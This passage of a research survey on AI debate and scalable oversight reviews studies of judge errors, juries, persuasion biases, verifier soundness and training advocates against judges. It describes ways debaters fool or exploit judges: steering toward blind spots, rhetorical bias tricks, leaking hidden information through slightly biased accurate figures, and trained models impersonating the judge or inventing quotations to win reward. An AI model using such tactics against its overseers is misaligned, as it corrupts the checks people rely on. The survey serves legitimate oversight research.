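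Bob can't write out a rule that covers every possible question, so Irving uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, to apply it. Cliff says whether to mark each question, then returns to his saved state. The judge tests him on random questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. Cliff must have thought about a great many questions in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

It is also unclear which questions ε should refer to. If people get 1% of everyday questions wrong, trained debaters could ask them almost only questions from that 1%. Developers can run the debaters to see which questions they ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

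In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could provide better answers for comparison. Failing that, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little. That would show how much error the protocol can allow for and still be useful, but people might make more errors than that. Wei Dai also pointed out that the answers relevant to one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, in which case Bob can rewrite them all.

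### Juries

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. *AI alignment is a human problem*, which he wrote with colleagues, lists biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows how systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

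Juries help when jurors make different mistakes. If 30% of people have a misconception about a question, a randomly chosen judge is wrong 30% of the time, but the majority of a random jury of eleven is wrong only about 8% of the time. If 70% of people have the misconception, the jury is wrong about 92% of the time. An advocate who can choose the question will look for misconceptions that most people share, so a jury can raise average accuracy and still make the advocate's best lies more successful.

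AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark among jurors that all ran on a Qwen3 model. By the standard formula, even a very large jury with a correlation of 0.95 provides only as much information as about 1.05 independent votes. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

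Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. When they combined the votes of people who had read debates, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individual judges in the same data, so majority voting added little. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%.

The researchers also gave panels of model judges true or false background beliefs and let them discuss the debates. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. The debaters argued for assigned statements, so the study didn't test debaters who look for a panel's blind spots.

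### How presentation sways human judges

In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, reported an experiment on persuasion. Language models debated four detective stories, with one debater accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each debater described the events, made an accusation and gave a rebuttal. The researchers then had a model rewrite one debater's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

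- anchoring, or giving too much weight to early information
- overlooking logical fallacies
- trusting technical language
- preferring longer arguments

They applied each bias to each side in turn and made two versions of each combination, which gave 64 altered debates alongside four unaltered ones. The analysis covered 369 participants, who each judged one debate without reading the story and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit.

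The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The altered side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the shift shows that presentation affects verdicts independently of the truth.

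The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of a typical rhetorical trick, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not be due to length alone.

Only one side in each debate used the tricks. If both debaters used them, the effects might partly cancel out, but a consultant has no opponent whose tricks could offset its own. The experiment had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether an opponent reduced the effect.

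The 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a trick may help people resist it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so participants may instead have been more likely to call a side biased once they had voted against it.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than the rewriting. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story used only one order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the difference may come from how hard the stories were.

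*Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols seemed to succeed. It found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so results from weaker models may understate how much human bias will matter later.

### When a person can be a sound verifier

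Zhang and colleagues require each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Their soundness guarantee also needs a limit on the chance that the reviewer carries out a check incorrectly. The reviewer decides in advance how much evidence is enough, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails or the permitted number of rounds runs out.

The proof works even if the rounds aren't independent, but it shows a trade-off between catching lies and accepting true claims. For example, Freivalds' random test of a matrix product exposes a wrong product at least half the time. If the person makes a mistake in 2% of checks, a wrong product passes each check with probability at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51. Seven checks bring the chance of accepting it below 1%, and a correct product passes all seven about 87% of the time. If the person makes a mistake in 10% of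 checks, it takes eight checks to bring the chance of accepting a wrong product below 1%, and a correct product passes all eight only 43% of the time.

Weak checks make the trade-off much worse. Suppose a conference schedule has 50 requirements and may contain one clash, and the organizer misjudges 2% of the requirements they check. To have a 95% chance of catching the clash, the organizer must check 49 requirements. A schedule with no clash would then pass only about 37% of the time.

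Zhang and colleagues also show that several small checks can meet both error targets even when one large check requiring the same total effort can't. In their matrix example, five random checks succeed where multiplying the matrices directly fails. They assumed the difficulty of each task rather than measuring it, and their simulations used only language models, so researchers still have to measure how reliably people perform such checks.

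The limit on false acceptance has to hold for every false claim, including one that a model has chosen because the organizer will wrongly accept it, so measuring average reliability wouldn't be enough. If the organizer always misreads one of the 50 requirements, the average error rate is 2%, but a schedule whose only clash involves that requirement always passes.

Model judges also have trouble meeting these conditions. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one language model defend answers to graduate-level science questions while a weaker one challenged them. In their main experiment, the weaker model accepted the original answer without revision on 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. On a harder test, some weaker pairs accepted answers that were no more accurate than those they rejected, and in some cases less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues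 conclude that the formal guarantees don't carry over to such models, which can miss errors and reject sound arguments.

### Correct verdicts with hidden aims

Even a judge who makes no mistakes controls only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies debaters who win with accurate statements but choose them to convey something else. In the paper's example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants people to blame neglected maintenance can prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that points to poor maintenance. The verdict is correct, but the debater has chosen what else the judge learns.

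In a search problem, a correct answer can carry extra information. Suppose a list has two halves, and a hidden fact determines which half contains three quarters of the correct entries. A program that returns a random correct entry will pick one from that half 75% of the time. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the answer reveals about 0.19 bits about the hidden fact. A program designed to favour one half can reveal more while still returning only correct entries.

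Holland and colleagues prove a similar result for the doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states the probability of each step's outcome. She can raise or lower every probability by a small amount Δ, depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. An honest Bob has only an estimate of each probability, so he accepts small differences. For a procedure with low sensitivity to errors (K = 1), any Δ below 1/2,400 leaves Alice's chance of winning almost unchanged.

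Over *T* steps, the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until it reaches a constant share of that fact. At Δ = 1/2,400, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. Each step reveals very little, but a long debate can reveal a substantial amount. This measure includes whatever someone could infer from the transcript, even if the judge doesn't notice it.

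As a partial remedy, Bob may also challenge the average error in Alice's figures over the last *W* steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant bias. With *W* = 10,000, this exposes a constant bias of 1/15,000 or more. If Alice's claim is true, she wins at least 60% of the time without such a bias and less than 1% of the time with it. But the judge has to check 10,000 steps instead of one, and Alice could still keep the average error near zero by raising some figures and lowering others in an agreed pattern.

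A debater may choose accurate evidence for its side effects. An opponent who only wants to win has no reason to object unless the rules reward objecting, so debate has no built-in advantage over consultancy on this problem. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent side effects from extra information, because it reveals only that the claim is true. But a person judging whether a bridge is unsafe needs to see the evidence, and someone has to choose which evidence to show.

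## Do human and model judges show the predicted gap?

The theorems describe ideal provers and verifiers, so any prediction about people or language models is an inference from them. Four inferences seem reasonable:

1. A lone advocate should harm only judges who lack soundness. Judges who rely on sound checks, and otherwise keep their own opinion, lose almost nothing by listening to a liar. If judges do worse with a consultant who defends a wrong answer than with no consultant, they are accepting claims without such checks.
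2. An opponent should help most when an answer fails through one flaw that is hard to find but easy to check. It should not help if it can't find the flaw or if the judge doesn't do the checking.
3. Further rounds should help on deeply nested questions, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game. They should add little when a single message can expose the flaw.
4. A second advocate who never challenges the first should add little, unless the judge tests the two for consistency. (An advocate for the opposite answer can challenge the first without replying to it, for example by naming the one bad document.)

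The studies in this section used human debaters or models that received no further training against the judge.

### Stories the judge can't read

In the story experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with people (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 wrote the arguments, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that was not significant.

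Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The judges started with almost no idea of the answer, so 60% accuracy was still slightly better than guessing. But many were too confident, and the average score in human consultancies was −1.24, worse than the −1 a judge would have scored by saying 50% at the start and stopping. These judges clearly lacked soundness, as one might expect when a judge hears only one advocate. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. A judge's accuracy in consultancy therefore depends on the consultant's skill at deception as well as on the judge's checks.

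The errors also fit the prediction about opponents. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, where an opponent could have quoted it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Debate did not improve on consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, and GPT-4 debaters quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did.

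Because the judge couldn't read the story, debate may have helped by supplying quotations rather than by exposing bad arguments. The amount of quotation doesn't explain the difference, since consultancies revealed more of the story on average (5.8%, compared with 3.5% for debates). But in a debate, one debater wanted the judge to find the truth and chose some of the quotations. The comparison was also imperfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, with a somewhat different group of participants.

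Khan and colleagues also hid the stories from the judges, but used language models as the experts. With debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that judges in that study did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. This suggests most of the benefit came from access to the text.

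Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. In six of them, covering mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks, but on these six it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only tasks among the six, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and the weakest judge did worse with debate. Much of the gap between debate and consultancy therefore came from the harm done by consultants who had to defend wrong answers.

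In open consultancy, however, where the consultant could choose its answer, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Judges did much better in debate when the stronger model chose the wrong answer, and slightly better in consultancy when it chose the right one. Because it usually chose the right one, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

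The researchers also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge model chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw, but the judge couldn't carry out the check needed to confirm it.

### A critic that may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published a version of debate without the hidden text or the forced lying. One model proposes a solution and defends it, and a second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They tested both on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from examples and applies it to a coloured grid.

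These tasks suit the prediction about hard-to-find flaws. A program is correct only if it gives the right output for every allowed input, so a single allowed input that gives a wrong output proves the program incorrect. Such an input can be hard to find, but a judge can check it by working through a few lines of code.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378. The last two columns below show how often judges had done their own checking when they reached a correct verdict.

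| Debaters and judge | Task | Consultancy score | Debate score | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
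| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the first three pairings, judges wrongly accepted 7 to 10 fewer solutions in every hundred and rejected correct ones about as rarely as before.

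Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution, and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken.

One programming problem illustrates both conditions. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's program treated any total of at least *n* as possible. A judge who saw only the solution tried the sample inputs and accepted it. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge then worked through a tree of three nodes, got a total of 5, and rejected the program because it would also have accepted a total of 3.

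In another problem, the critic of a gpt-oss proposer correctly said that the program failed when *n* = 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled this case separately, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The theory assumes a verifier who carries out checks correctly, so it doesn't predict any benefit from an opponent here.

There were only five pairings, and the three that gained were also the most capable, so the result may reflect general ability rather than these two conditions. A single language model rated how much checking the judges did, and no person reviewed a sample of its ratings.

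A later experiment supports the idea that the gap depends on what the judge can do alone. When the researchers gave the debates and consultancies of the first pairing to a judge as large as the debaters, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score hardly changed. The gap shrank from 14 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler prompt, the gap was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

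### Does an advocate do harm even when free to choose?

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added problems from mathematics competitions. They compared consultancy with showing the judge the solution and nothing else. In all three pairings, hearing the consultant defend the solution lowered the judge's score:

| Debaters and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
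|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

These consultants argued for their own solutions and were not told to defend wrong answers. Some of the solutions were wrong anyway, and judges who had no sound way to check them believed the consultants too readily. On code and puzzles, the defence changed the score less, by between −1 and +5 points.

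The table also shows why the baseline matters. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but did no better than showing the solution without any argument, so the critic made up for the harm the consultant had done. Debate improved on the solution alone only in the first pairing.

A commenter with experience of earlier debate experiments raised two objections, one of which was that macro-F1 may favour debate. If two judges are both guessing, macro-F1 gives a lower score to one who says "right" most of the time than to one who says it half the time. The researchers calculated that, for the larger Qwen models on code, random judges who said "right" as often as the real ones would have scored 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That is a gap of about 1 point, compared with 14 for the real judges. In plain accuracy, the three pairings that gained in the original study improved by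 7.6 to 10.9 points.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a critic that is free to agree and has no reason to mislead is closer to a second grader than to an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate isn't adversarial, and they report that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Solutions that fool the critic are probably harder to judge, which explains part of the drop. But the researchers think the judges were probably often just following the critic. If so, the gains show that a better-informed second model improves the verdict, but not that the judge could resist a critic that lied.

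### Further rounds and second consultants

Removing all the later speeches made no measurable difference to debate. In the three pairings that gained, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening agreed with judges who read the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one, and they report that Khan and colleagues found the same.

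The theory predicts this for questions that one message can settle. Once a critic has named an input on which a program fails, the judge needs no further argument, and one quotation may be enough to answer a question about a story. These results therefore neither support nor weaken the claim that long debates can settle harder questions. A fair test would need to vary the number of rounds and use questions with many layers, such as games of increasing length.

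The models may also have used the extra rounds poorly. In one puzzle, a critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated the mistake. Some evidence from human debates suggests that replies can help. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

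Elasky and colleagues also tested whether a second consultant could replace the critic. Two consultants each wrote a program and defended it without seeing the other's work, and the judge ruled on both programs. For the larger Qwen models, the score rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, which was not a significant difference. For the smaller ones, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003). The test was preliminary and covered only code, but the results fit the prediction that a second advocate adds little if neither challenges the other.

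The judge had no consistency test of the kind that gives separated provers their power. Such a test would be simple for programs, because if two programs give different outputs for the same input, and the problem allows only one right output, at least one program is wrong. A judge who could run both programs on many inputs would sometimes catch an error that neither consultant mentioned, but would miss an error that both programs shared.

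*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses a different form of double consultancy, in which the two consultants defend opposite answers. The second consultant can supply the decisive counterexample, so the null result for code provides little evidence about that format.

Some judges may find open conflict hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This fits the finding that an objection helps only judges who can use it. But the two models can agree on a falsehood, and the theory does not rule this out.

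### Judges who already have an opinion

In the story experiments, judges had no reason to favour either answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead asked people about claims on COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a claim before and after three rounds with GPT-4o advisers. Judges could question the advisers in both debate and consultancy, which removes a common confound, since many studies let only consultancy judges ask questions.

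Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The average for consultancy hides two large and opposite effects, which appear when the published results are grouped by whether the consultant was right:

| Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant defends the truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant defends a falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |
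| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

People judged much less accurately after hearing a consultant defend a falsehood than when they relied on their own opinion. The theory predicts this for judges who lack soundness, and being able to ask questions didn't prevent it. The table also shows how much the result depends on assigning consultants wrong answers. If people responded to consultants the same way however often the consultants were right, consultancy would match debate's 70% accuracy once consultants were right about 70% of the time. Above that, consultancy would do better on average, though a deceptive consultant would still fool most judges.

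People with mainstream views were right significantly more often after debate (71.1%) than after consultancy (55.9%), but the difference for sceptics was not significant (69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy). The advisers also had source documents to cite, so the side defending the truth may simply have had better material.

Carro and colleagues asked people about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants. Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

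The two groups started almost 10 points apart, so people in the debate group had more wrong beliefs to correct. The final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.75% don't differ significantly by a simple test (p is about 0.25), but the changes in accuracy do (p is about 0.03, without correction for multiple comparisons).

Of the 54 people who started out wrong in a debate, 19 switched to the right answer, compared with 16 of 39 in consultancy, a slightly higher share. But only 4 of the 38 people who started out right abandoned the right answer in a debate, compared with 18 of 41 in consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern among people with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. In both studies, the opponent mainly helped by protecting correct beliefs against a persuasive falsehood, which is close to what soundness means.

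Weaker model judges gave mixed results in the study by Carro and colleagues. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with debate, which was not quite a significant drop. With consultancy, it fell significantly, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% with debate.

These judges already knew most of the answers, so an opponent had little to tell them. To create more disagreement, the researchers instructed models to hold either true or false general beliefs about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but left Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy almost unchanged. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude had been given, raising its accuracy from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and lowering it from 13% to 8% with false ones. The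 researchers had told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard good reasons. Some models may have followed the first instruction more closely, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure whether they could evaluate the arguments.

The researchers suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is neither too small nor too large. But they didn't vary the gap directly, and people differ from models in many other ways. They compared debate with consultancy for only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, so the mixed results for the other models show only whether debate improved on the judge's own opinion.

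### Why accuracy can't measure a complexity class

None of these results can show that debate reaches PSPACE or that consultancy stops at NP. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the length of the question. No benchmark is hard in this sense, because it has a fixed number of questions and a program can store all the answers and look them up.

Average accuracy is also weak evidence of soundness because it doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. Suppose one judge has an independent two-thirds chance of being right each time it hears a question, while another is always right on two thirds of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both are 67% accurate, but repetition removes only the first judge's errors, and an adversary who knows which questions the second judge gets wrong can deceive it every time.

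Experiments can still test how the gap changes with the size of the problem. Suppose a judge is looking for one bad document, hears only a consultant, and has time for 1,000 random checks. The judge will find the document half the time among 2,000 documents but almost never among a million. If an opponent can find the document and point it out, the judge needs only one check at either size. A study that varied the number of documents should therefore find that the gap between consultancy and debate widens as the number increases, as long as the opponent keeps finding the bad one. The studies described here compared the protocols on fixed sets of questions, so they can show that a gap exists but not how it changes with size.

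## What happens when advocates are optimized against the judge?

Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including the one best at fooling the verifier. The experiments in the previous section each tested a few advocates that had not been trained against the judge. Training advocates against the judge is a closer test of the theory because it rewards whatever convinces the judge, and so searches for arguments that fool the judge.

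Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of the arguments that a consultant might write for a false claim. A consultant who sends one at random succeeds 1% of the time. A consultant who drafts 100 and sends the one the judge would find most convincing succeeds 63% of the time, and one who drafts 1,000 almost always succeeds. Against a sound verifier, this kind of search can't raise the success rate above a fixed limit, such as the 2/101 in the sum-check example, because that limit already covers the best possible liar.

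Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task better. An advocate trained against an unsound judge can learn to do this, and the judge then accepts more and more answers while fewer of them are right. If that pattern doesn't appear, the judge may be sound, or the training may have failed to find the arguments that would fool the judge.

### Choosing what the judge sees

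Irving and colleagues optimized debaters against a judge in the 2018 digit experiment that Guan and colleagues later adapted for rewinding. One player named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels from the digit's strokes. A search program with full access to the judge chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations. The liar could try all nine false digits and won if any of them convinced the judge.

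The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. With random pixels, the judges named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six and 48.2% with four. Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar instead, the honest player won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The experiment had no consultant, so it can't show whether debate beats consultancy. The judge had learned only from random pixels, so it treated pixels chosen by a liar as ordinary evidence. Irving and colleagues chose this setup because training the judge together with the players would have required the true answers, which debate is supposed not to need.

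A 2026 experiment added both a consultant and a trained judge. The judge saw four of the 36 cells in an image of a digit, an item of clothing or an everyday object. The consultant named a class, such as "shoe", and revealed the cells that made the judge most confident in it. In debate, the first player named whichever class would score best, so nobody had to lie. Each player then revealed two cells, and the opponent tried to lower the judge's confidence in that class. The main measure was how often the named class was right.

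To vary the selection pressure, the researchers ranked each player's options by the judge's score and had the player pick at random from the top *k*. With *k* = 1, the player always took the top-ranked option. At the other extreme, it revealed cells at random but still named the class with the highest average score over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. This weakest consultant's answer therefore combined the same judge's verdicts on many different parts of one image, as an ensemble does.

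The table shows how often the named class was right when the judge had learned only from random cells. The altered images had the same average and pixel correlations in every class, so these simple statistics did not distinguish the classes.

| Images | Ensemble of the judge | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
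| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Objects | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Objects, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

On all six image sets, the strongest consultant was 3 to 23 points less accurate than the weakest. The strongest debaters beat the strongest consultant by 5 to 23 points, but they did about as well as the ensemble on most sets and 4 points worse on one. Even at the best level of selection pressure for each set, debate beat the ensemble by at most 2.9 points.

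The researchers concluded that the opponent mainly guarded against reward hacking. Because the opponent chose half the cells, the first player couldn't rely on a rare combination that fooled the judge. Averaging over all combinations had much the same effect. The researchers saw little sign of the mechanism that complexity theory describes.

Their second set of judges supports this reading, since an opponent added almost nothing once a judge had learned to expect selected evidence. These judges learned to predict the true class from the cells that players chose against them. When the judge could also see the class the first player had named, consultancy got 94.4% of digits right, and debates in which each player revealed both cells at once got 93.4% to 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule. On the altered clothing images, consultancy got 75.5% and these debates got 75.4% to 76.2%. Debates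 in which the players alternated single cells did worse than consultancy on both sets of images.

This is only weak evidence against the checking power that the theorems describe. The judge lacked information about the hidden cells, which more computation could not have supplied, whereas the verifier in the theorems lacks computing time. Four cells also leave little room for a nested argument. Averaging worked well because random parts of an image carry a lot of information about its class, while random lines from a book seldom contain the answer to a question about it.

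### Self-play with stories

An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had tuned on human verdicts because the untuned version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Consultants trained in a similar way persuaded the judge more often, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

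The researchers also broke down the accuracy gap between consultancy and debate. Over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant. Averaging its verdicts from two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised this to 72%, and double consultancy, where the judge reads both cases together, raised it to 75%. With debate, accuracy was 77%. Hearing both sides accounts for 7 of the 9 points, and replies for 2 at most. The judge was just as accurate in single-turn debates, where nobody could reply, as in two-turn debates.

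The last 2 points may not come from replies either, because training changed the two kinds of advocate differently. By the end, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated their first. The versions of the debater that did well with the tuned judge also did well with an untuned GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests they had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

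### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate on problems where the judge could read everything. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on rewards that another model assigns. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the one-sided baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In debate, the judge also read a critique by Bob, played by the same model as Alice. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the rest.

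The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. They tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. If the judge accepts *a* right and *b* wrong solutions, and rejects *c* right and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

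Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.69. Now suppose Alice learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. Her reward rises from 69% to 95%, while the coefficient falls to 0.15.

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's correlation with the truth fell. By 30% of the way through training, she was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob in about 90% of her solutions. With debate, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak.

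| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. The gain at the peak is only 2 points, but staying at the peak matters more in practice, because without true answers nobody can tell when to stop training. Part of the stability may come from slower learning, since the learning rate was cut to a quarter for debate and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if Bob contributed nothing, although they don't easily explain the higher peak.

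Bob learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs with no length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. The main runs capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Bob then often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. The researchers think debate training leads players to hack the judge by default, unless some rule restrains them.

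Another experiment used a weaker judge, who couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in under fifty words. Bob now made up quotations, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply raised the judge's accuracy close to what debate had achieved with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply had made no difference. This resembles what the theory predicts, since an extra round should help most when the judge can check least on her own.

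### When the critic wins too often

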